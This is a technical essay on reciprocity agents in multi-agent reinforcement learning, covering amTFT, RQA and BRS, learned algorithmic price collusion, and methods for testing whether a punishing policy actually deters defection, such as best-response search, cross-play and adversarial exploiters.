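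The state of the game can also record past defections. Geng and colleagues analyse a game with a productive state and a degraded one. Any defection leads to the degraded state, and mutual cooperation restores the productive one. Suppose a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 4 in the productive state but only 2 in the degraded state. A player who defects saves 1 point now but receives 2 fewer on the next turn, so always cooperating is stable once the discount factor exceeds 1/2. Neither player retaliates, because the penalty comes from the environment. Clean Up, where dirt builds up if nobody cleans, has some of the same structure.

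Selfish learners can even cooperate by mistake, with no memory and no penalty. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) traces how this happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma. While both learners cooperate, each forms a high estimate of the value of cooperation. When one occasionally tries defection, it gets an even higher reward and switches, and the other soon follows. Mutual defection then lowers their estimates for defection, but their estimates for cooperation stay high because neither is trying it, so both soon return to cooperating. The cycle disappears if the learners update their estimates for all actions at the same speed.

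Mistaken cooperation is worse for a reciprocity agent than win-stay, lose-shift. With mistaken cooperation, the network doesn't respond to its partner at all, so during a punishment it may keep cooperating even with a partner that defects every turn.

A designer might also deliberately bias a learner towards cooperation. In *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, Compte (2023) lets each player choose a fixed bonus that its learner adds to its estimate of the value of cooperating. A bonus so large that the learner always cooperates leaves the player open to exploitation, but a moderate one can be in each player's own interest because it helps the pair recover after a run of defections. Compte warns that outsiders may find such a bias hard to detect.

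The hostile term in RQA, Morri and colleagues' method, counteracts all of this. If two punishers are trained with a weight of λ on lowering each other's reward, then in the game above mutual cooperation is worth 3(1 − λ) to each of them and mutual defection is worth 1 − λ. Both still prefer mutual cooperation when λ is below 1, but they prefer mutual defection when it is above 1.

### Cooperation that buyers pay for

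Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to make. Buyers purchase 10 − p units at the lower price, p, and split them evenly between the sellers if the prices are equal. Each seller can take the whole market by charging slightly less than the other, so competition drives the price down to zero.

At a price p, the sellers' joint profit is p(10 − p), which is highest when p is 5. The buyers' surplus, the most they would have paid minus what they do pay, is (10 − p)²/2.

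| Price | Sellers' joint profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 | 42 |
| 5 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |

When the price rises from 0 to 5, buyers lose 37.5. The sellers receive 25 of this, and the other 12.5 is lost to everyone, because some buyers go without a product that would have cost nothing to supply.

Training on the sellers' joint profit would teach the cooperative policies to charge 5, which gives each seller 12.5. If the partner cuts its price to 4, it takes the whole market and earns 24, so an amTFT agent records a debit of 11.5 and starts a price war. At a price of zero the partner forgoes 12.5 a turn, and at δ = 0.95 one turn of the price war is just enough to make the cut unprofitable.

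This agent deters price cuts well. Its punishment is only slightly stronger than necessary, and the threat is credible because selfish sellers would charge zero anyway. But it punishes the partner for a price cut that made buyers 5.5 better off, and buyers get the competitive price only while the punishment lasts.

A designer could include buyers' surplus in the training reward. At price p, the total of profit and surplus is 50 − p²/2, which is highest at a price of zero. If surplus gets half the weight of profit, the reward is highest at a price of 10/3. The seller that pays for the training has a reason not to do this, because it would earn less than it does by colluding.

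### Pricing programs that learned high prices

Sellers may learn to charge high prices without being trained to cooperate. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put two Q-learners in a simulated market for competing products. Each chose among 15 prices, saw both sellers' previous prices and was rewarded only for its own profit. On a scale from 0 for competition to 100% for monopoly, the sellers' extra profit averaged between 70% and 90%, depending on the learning settings. The average was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

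The researchers then froze the learned policies and forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and in most cases both prices returned to their original levels after five to seven periods. The seller that was forced to cut its price ended up worse off in more than 95% of cases. Learners that could not see past prices earned little more than the competitive profit. These results suggest that the learners had found a form of reciprocity on their own.

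Learning took 850,000 periods on average at a typical setting. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) reduced this to about 50,000 with soft actor-critic, a neural-network method that learns from batches of past experience. At one price change an hour, 50,000 periods would still take almost six years. The extra profit was also smaller, about 30% on average.

For evidence from outside simulations, Frick points to a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors both adopted pricing algorithms. A station's margins did not change significantly if it adopted one and its competitor did not.

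### Learned punishment or failed learning

Economists disagree about what keeps these prices high. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes *genuine* collusion, which rests on a scheme of reward and punishment, from *spurious* collusion, in which the learners have simply failed to find a profitable price cut.

Calvano and colleagues regard the collusion they found as genuine. When they forced a small price cut, both sellers cut their prices further before raising them again, which would be odd if prices were merely drifting back to their earlier level. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) takes the same view and compares the learned behaviour to Abreu's simple plans, in which each deviation starts a fixed punishment. The pricing algorithm in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) learned to punish a deviation for one period and then forgive,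 a rule that a firm could just as well write by hand.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the original experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers. A forced one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, which confirmed the original finding. But in 960 pairs, the rival also cut its price after a forced price *increase*. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same resting point or cycle from every possible starting point, so they would have recovered from any disturbance.

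That last finding is weaker evidence against punishment than it looks. Two win-stay, lose-shift players also return to cooperation whatever happened in the previous round, and their policies form an equilibrium in which neither player gains by defecting. A forgiving punishment has to lead back to cooperation in some cases, and doing so in every case doesn't make it an accident.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze each seller's trained policy and calculated the exact best response to it, allowing any sequence of prices. Switching to the best response raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average, and both sellers were already playing one in only one pair. The learners had missed these responses because they experimented less and less as training went on, and so rarely tried prices outside their routine.

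By contrast, Calvano and colleagues had reported that about half of their sessions reached a Nash equilibrium, and that the average loss from not playing a best response was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation checked only one-step improvements, after which the seller returns to its learned policy. This is plausible, since the original paper describes solving a system of linear equations, which can give the value of a fixed plan but can't find the best one. Differences in training may also explain part of the gap. In five pairs trained until their policies were stable, as in the original experiment, the best response gained 10.4%.

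In 36% of the tests of Frick's newer learners, a one-period price cut was unprofitable, and the rival's response looked like punishment followed by a gradual return. Of these cuts, 83% remained unprofitable when the seller repeated them for five periods. But the 36% alone isn't a reliable measure of learned punishment, because the share of unprofitable cuts was 41% early in training, when prices were still close to the competitive level and there was little to gain by undercutting. When cuts were profitable, the gain was typically only hundredths of a percent.

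Morri and colleagues used PPO for the selfish partners in their experiments. In Frick's market, PPO reached more than 80% of the extra monopoly profit within about 5,000 periods, but did so by charging high prices whatever the rival did.

On this evidence, Q-learners develop responses that make a brief price cut unprofitable, but those responses often fail against a rival that plans several moves ahead. High prices alone don't show whether a policy would punish a price cut.

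The distinction matters if a seller's reciprocity agent takes its punishing policy from selfish training of this kind. If its cooperative policy earns the full monopoly profit, and two selfish policies together earn 85% of the extra profit that monopoly pricing brings over competitive pricing, as Calvano and colleagues' sellers did in their main setting, then the punishment is weak. Once prices have settled, a compliant partner loses only 15% as much in each turn of punishment as it would in a turn of competitive pricing. If the selfish policy charges high prices unconditionally, the partner can undercut it throughout the punishment and earn more than it would by cooperating. Buyers face high prices from the agent in both phases. A hostile punishing policy would restore the threat of a price war, but it would also make the price-fixing more stable.

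## Why reading the switching rule misses these faults, and which tests find them

Two sellers' agents can run the same switching rule and differ only in their punishing networks, yet one starts a price war after a price cut while the other keeps charging buyers a high price.

Suppose two agents in the three-action game use the rule from Reciprocal Q-Augmentation (RQA), both with a threshold of 2 and a punishment length of one turn. When the partner defects, each agent records a shortfall of 3 and switches to its punishing policy. One agent has learned to punish with D (defect) and the other with S (sabotage). At δ = 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 30 to the partner in both cases. Defecting whenever cooperation resumes is worth 30.53 against the agent that plays D, but only 21.05 against the agent that plays S. The two agents have the same code and settings, so comparing their programs line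 by line would not reveal that defecting benefits the partner against one agent and loses it almost a third of its payoff against the other.

### How a rule can confirm its own error

An amTFT agent punishes for longer if its punishing policy is mild, so it seems better protected. But it calculates the punishment length k with a stored model of the partner, and that model can be wrong.

Suppose the agent punishes with D, a single defection triggers punishment, δ is 0.9 and the severity factor α is 2. The model of the partner should play D during the punishment, but it plays C (cooperate), perhaps because somebody loaded the wrong network. In the agent's simulation, one turn of punishment gives the partner 0 instead of 3. The loss, discounted to the moment of the defection, is 2.7, which is more than twice the 1 that the partner gained, so the agent sets k = 1. The real partner plays D and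 gets 2, so it loses only 0.9.

| | In the agent's simulation | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's move during punishment | C | D |
| Partner's loss from one turn | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Partner's net gain from defecting | −1.7 | 0.1 |
| Shortest punishment that satisfies the rule | 1 turn | 3 turns |

The partner can repeat this each time cooperation resumes. The agent then alternates between getting 0 and 2, an average of 1 a turn, half of what it would get by always defecting.

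The agent's own calculations would show no error, because it measures the debit correctly and the predicted loss satisfies the inequality. Running more simulations would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong partner's loss. Lerer and Peysakhovich's published algorithm also ignores what the partner does during a punishment, since it adds debits to the balance only while the agent is cooperating.

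A designer could catch this error with little extra work, because an amTFT agent already has to know its partner's reward function. The agent could record what the partner earned during each punishment and compare that with the simulation. In this example, the partner would earn 2 during the first punishment, compared with 0 in the simulation. In a noisier game like Coins, the agent would have to average over many punishments.

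A large α also gives some protection. If the simulation overstates the partner's loss by a factor of m, the punishment is certain to be long enough only if α is at least m/δ. Here m is 3, so α would have to be about 3.3. The same mix-up would be less serious in Coins. Going by the whole-game averages, a cooperator loses 124 points when its partner turns selfish, and 66 if it turns selfish too, so m is about 1.9. But a designer who doesn't know the model is wrong can't choose α this way, and a higher α makes every false alarm more harmful.

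Because RQA's punishment length is fixed, the agent does not forecast the partner's loss. It therefore has no forecast that could be wrong or that it could compare with the partner's real behaviour.

### Faults that the rule does expose

amTFT's calculations reveal some weak punishers. If δ is 0.5 and the model of the partner correctly plays D, no length of selfish punishment outweighs the gain from defecting, so an agent with α = 2 never finds a sufficient k. A punishment that benefits the partner is even easier to spot, because the simulated loss is negative. Lerer and Peysakhovich's pseudo-code doesn't handle either case, so a designer should add an instruction that stops the agent or alerts its operator.

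Reading the rule can also expose mistakes in the rule itself. One line of the same pseudo-code bases the punishment on the balance W, and the next bases it on the threshold T. If the threshold is 1 and a single large defection raises the balance to 5, a punishment based on T would be set to outweigh only a fifth of what the partner gained. A reader can work out from the formulas that consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC) tolerates cheating within its slack and that amTFT ignores a partner who does harm without profiting.

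The formulas help less with waste and credibility. amTFT's condition for k includes the partner's values but not the agent's own. A punisher that loses 4 points a turn would therefore get the same k as one that loses nothing, if they harmed the partner equally. Neither rule includes outsiders' payoffs.

### The same policies under two rules

An experimenter can tell a fault in the rule from a fault in the policies by changing one and keeping the other. Peysakhovich and Lerer ran CCC and amTFT on the same 18 trained pairs of Pong agents. The two rules did about equally well under ordinary scoring, but only amTFT still deterred defection when the penalties were rare and large. The networks and the game were the same for both, so this difference comes from the rule.

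When each point has a 10% chance of causing a large loss, a defector has to score seven times before CCC is more likely than not to have seen a loss it can react to. amTFT compares expected rewards, which are the same under both scoring systems, but it needs many more simulations to estimate them when they depend on rare events. That may be why two amTFT agents averaged −3.6 together under risky scoring instead of −1.6, while two CCC agents averaged −0.2.

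A careful reader can predict this fault from the rule. Peysakhovich and Lerer explain that CCC needs longer games when rewards are noisy or when play is slow to reach its long-run averages. In Coins, where a stolen coin hurts its owner at once, they found CCC as effective as rules that look ahead.

### One rule with several punishers

No published study appears to have run the converse experiment, which would keep the rule and the cooperative policies and change only the punisher. Stastny and colleagues replaced amTFT's selfish punisher with a hostile one but didn't compare the two. Morri and colleagues ran one rule with frozen policies and with policies that were still learning, but this changed the cooperative policy as well as the punishing one.

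Lerer and Peysakhovich had most of the data needed for a version of this test. They trained 100 pairs of policies for Coins and applied the same rule to them, but they published only averages for each type of agent. An average IncentC of 33 could come from punishers that all deter defection about equally well, or from a mixture of very good ones and useless ones. Separate scores for each punisher would show how much its effectiveness depends on luck in training. They couldn't be used to compare training objectives, because all of these punishers came from selfish self-play.

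A full experiment should include a control agent whose punishing policy does no harm, such as a copy of its cooperative policy. If partners cooperate as much with this agent as with the original, something other than punishment is making them cooperate. Morri and colleagues' always-cooperative agent is effectively such a control, and its results differ between games.

| Game | Highest possible total | Two PPO agents | PPO and always-cooperative RQA | PPO and frozen switching RQA |
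|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 4.4 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 6.7 | 8.00 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 13.4 | 19.3 |

In Stag Hunt, more than half of the improvement over two PPO agents occurred without any punishment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the total of 4.4 mostly reflects exploitation, because a defector and a cooperator together get 4. The switch to a punishing policy clearly mattered in that game.

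An amTFT agent recalculates k for each punisher, so it is worth testing punishers both with k fixed and with k free to vary. Fixing k isolates the effect of the punishing policy, while letting it vary shows how well the whole agent compensates for a weak one. When k varies, a punisher may look adequate only because the agent uses it for a very long time.

### Tests of the punishing phase

The most direct test for weakness is to freeze the agent and train a new partner against its punishment and the cooperation that follows. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest letting the learner observe k, so that one network can learn to respond to punishments of different lengths.

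In the three-action game, the learner would discover D. The measured loss for the first turn would fall from 3 to 1, and the agent would set k to 3 instead of 1.

Cross-play is an easier check to run because it uses existing policies. The tester pairs the punisher with partner policies from other training runs and compares their payoffs with that of the partner it trained with. If the others lose much less, the punisher has learned to exploit one partner's habits. The tester can also pair selfish policies with each other. If two from the same run earn much more together than two from different runs, they may have learned to cooperate with each other, in which case neither will punish its partner much when that partner cooperates.

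To test a punishment for waste and credibility, the tester has to measure the agent's own payoff. This takes little extra work in amTFT, whose simulations already include both players. The tester can then hold the partner's policy fixed and train a best response for the agent, to see how much the agent would gain by abandoning the punishment. In the three-action game, that gain is 0 per turn if the agent punishes a defector with D and 3 if it uses S. A gain above 0 shows that the threat isn't credible, but only if skipping the punishment has no later consequences, as in amTFT and RQA.

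None of these measurements would reveal harm to people outside the game. To detect it, the tester has to record outsiders' payoffs separately during cooperation and during punishment. If outsiders do much better during punishment, as buyers do in a price war, the designer should ask who benefits from the cooperation. Someone still has to decide which outsiders to count, because the game's reward functions don't include them.

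### What a search found in POLA's agents

Work on agents with no written switching rule shows the value of testing against a best response most clearly. POLA, an opponent-shaping method, trains an agent to account for how its behaviour affects what its partner learns. Its agents reciprocated in the Coin Game, a version of Coins on a three-by-three board. But POLA looks only a few learning steps ahead, and Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) suspected in *Best Response Shaping* that a partner that kept optimising for longer could exploit POLA's agents.

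One test used Monte Carlo tree search, a program that picks each move by simulating possible continuations of the game against the agent. Against POLA's agents, the search earned more by sometimes defecting than it would have by always cooperating.

Their own method, best response shaping (BRS), trains the agent against a similar opponent called the detective, a network that learns to do as well as possible against whichever agent it faces. For each move it could make, the detective simulates 16 short continuations against the current agent, then bases its choice on the results. The agent learns from how changes in its own behaviour would change the detective's choices. The tree search cooperated throughout when it played the finished BRS agents.

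| Measurement | POLA | BRS | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's return against constant defection | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.31 for an agent that never retaliates |
| Agent's return against its own kind | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.34 for two unconditional cooperators |
| Agent cooperates at the start | 56% | Almost 100% | – |
| Agent retaliates when the partner breaks off cooperation | 22 of 72 times | 798 of 950 times | – |

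On the first measurement, POLA looks like the tougher agent. Several later projects use constant defection as a check. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), for example, reports that its agents cooperate with themselves and with unconditional cooperators, and that constant defectors don't exploit them. A designer who relied on the constant-defection check would have preferred POLA's agents to the BRS ones.

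The last row, from games between the two kinds of agent, suggests why this would have been a mistake. POLA's agents rarely cooperated with a partner in the middle of a fight, but they usually let the first offence pass. A partner that mostly cooperates and occasionally steals a coin can exploit that leniency, whereas a constant defector never does because it never stops fighting. The figure of 22 out of 72 is a rough estimate, since BRS agents seldom broke off cooperation first.

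The POLA agents also differed from one another, although all six came from the same code. Two of them exploited unconditional cooperators and couldn't cooperate with copies of themselves. The other four were more cooperative, but other POLA agents and strategies found by the search exploited them. Against each of the six, the search found a better strategy than always cooperating.

An agent can do well against a best response and still have serious faults. Aghajohari and colleagues also trained BRS agents without the method's self-play step. In a short repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents learned to defect in the first round and then copy the partner's last move. In an endless game, the best reply to such an agent is to cooperate every time, so a search would find no profitable way to defect. Yet two copies of the agent would defect forever. In the Coin Game, agents trained this way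 made the search opponent cooperate a lot while cooperating only a little in return. Testing therefore requires matching agents with copies of themselves as well as running the search.

### When a search finds nothing

A profitable way to cheat proves the agent has a fault, because anyone can replay the exploit against it. A search that finds none may have been too weak, since the gain it measures is only a lower bound on what the best possible partner could gain. Likewise, the loss measured during punishment is an upper bound on what that partner would lose, so a value of k based on it may be too small.

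*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) proposed learning a best response for games too large for an exact calculation. Its estimates converged to the true value in small games, where the answer could be checked. In large games, the method learned to exploit even an AlphaZero agent. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) used trained exploiters against Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker. The exploiters won about 1 unit a round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones, and the paper warns that a better exploiter might win more. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three exploiters by different methods and keeps the best result, but still describes it as a lower bound.

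A long record of success can be misleading. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents that won more than 97% of their games against the Go program KataGo running at superhuman settings. The opponents were not good at Go but won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, and human experts could learn to do the same.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tried three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most successful new attacks were variations on the old one. So a punishing policy that has survived one search, or that a designer has repaired after a failed test, still needs a new search.

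Research on reciprocity has also used repeated rounds of attack and repair. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, use training to discover the rule by which an agent updates its policy after each match. They note that a high return in training doesn't establish robustness against opponents that target the rule. In each of six rounds, they therefore freeze the rule, train an exploiter that can see the agent's current policy, and add the exploiter to the pool of opponents before training continues. Given the results in Go, a seventh exploiter that the agent has never met would be a better test than any of the six.

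A tester can make a failed search more informative by first running the same search on an agent with a known fault. In the three-action game, the tester could set k to 1 with a selfish punisher, so that a partner gains 0.1 by cheating. If the search doesn't find this fault, then finding nothing in the real agent means very little. Lerer and Peysakhovich's failed attempt to retrain partners in Pong shows why this check is needed. They attribute the failure partly to an unstable learning algorithm, so it provides almost no evidence about the punishing policy.

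Even a perfect search would show only whether a partner can profit by deviating. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), a study of a seven-player strategy board game, points out that agents can be hard to exploit without playing well. They could all follow prearranged moves and unite against anyone who deviated. A price-fixing cartel with an effective threat would score very well on this test for the same reason.

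### Parts that a tester can separate

Aghajohari and colleagues argue that designing a version of tit-for-tat by hand for each new game is neither desirable nor feasible, and that training should discover reciprocity instead. amTFT partly answers this objection, because a person writes only the switching rule and training supplies the behaviour. This division also lets a tester start an amTFT agent in its punishing phase, hold it there and measure the damage. A POLA agent has no separate punishing phase, so Aghajohari and colleagues had to infer retaliation from which coins the agents took after which events, and they got only 72 examples of the most important event.

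The separate parts also make repairs easier. If the punishing policy is too weak, a designer can replace it without changing the cooperative policy. In a single network, training the agent to retaliate more strongly may change how it cooperates.

Separating two parts of a system doesn't guarantee that either is readable. Lee and colleagues keep their update rule separate from the policy it trains, in the hope that the rule will transfer between games, but the rule is itself a neural network. In a reciprocity agent, the name "punishing policy" describes only what the designer meant the network to do.

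Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, show what a stronger argument for separate parts would look like. They divide a task among several learned policies and give each a specification that requires it to reach a stated goal with at least a minimum probability if it starts under certain conditions. They prove that if every policy meets its specification, the combined system meets the specification for the whole task. If a policy can't meet its specification, their method adjusts the requirements on the parts to account for this.

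amTFT's theorem has a similar form, since it derives the behaviour of the whole agent from conditions on its policies. But those conditions are harder to check. A specification for the punishing policy would have to state how much the partner loses whatever the partner does, and verifying that requires the same open-ended search for a best response. The parts also interact, so a designer who retrains the cooperative policy has to test the punishing policy again, even if nobody has changed it.
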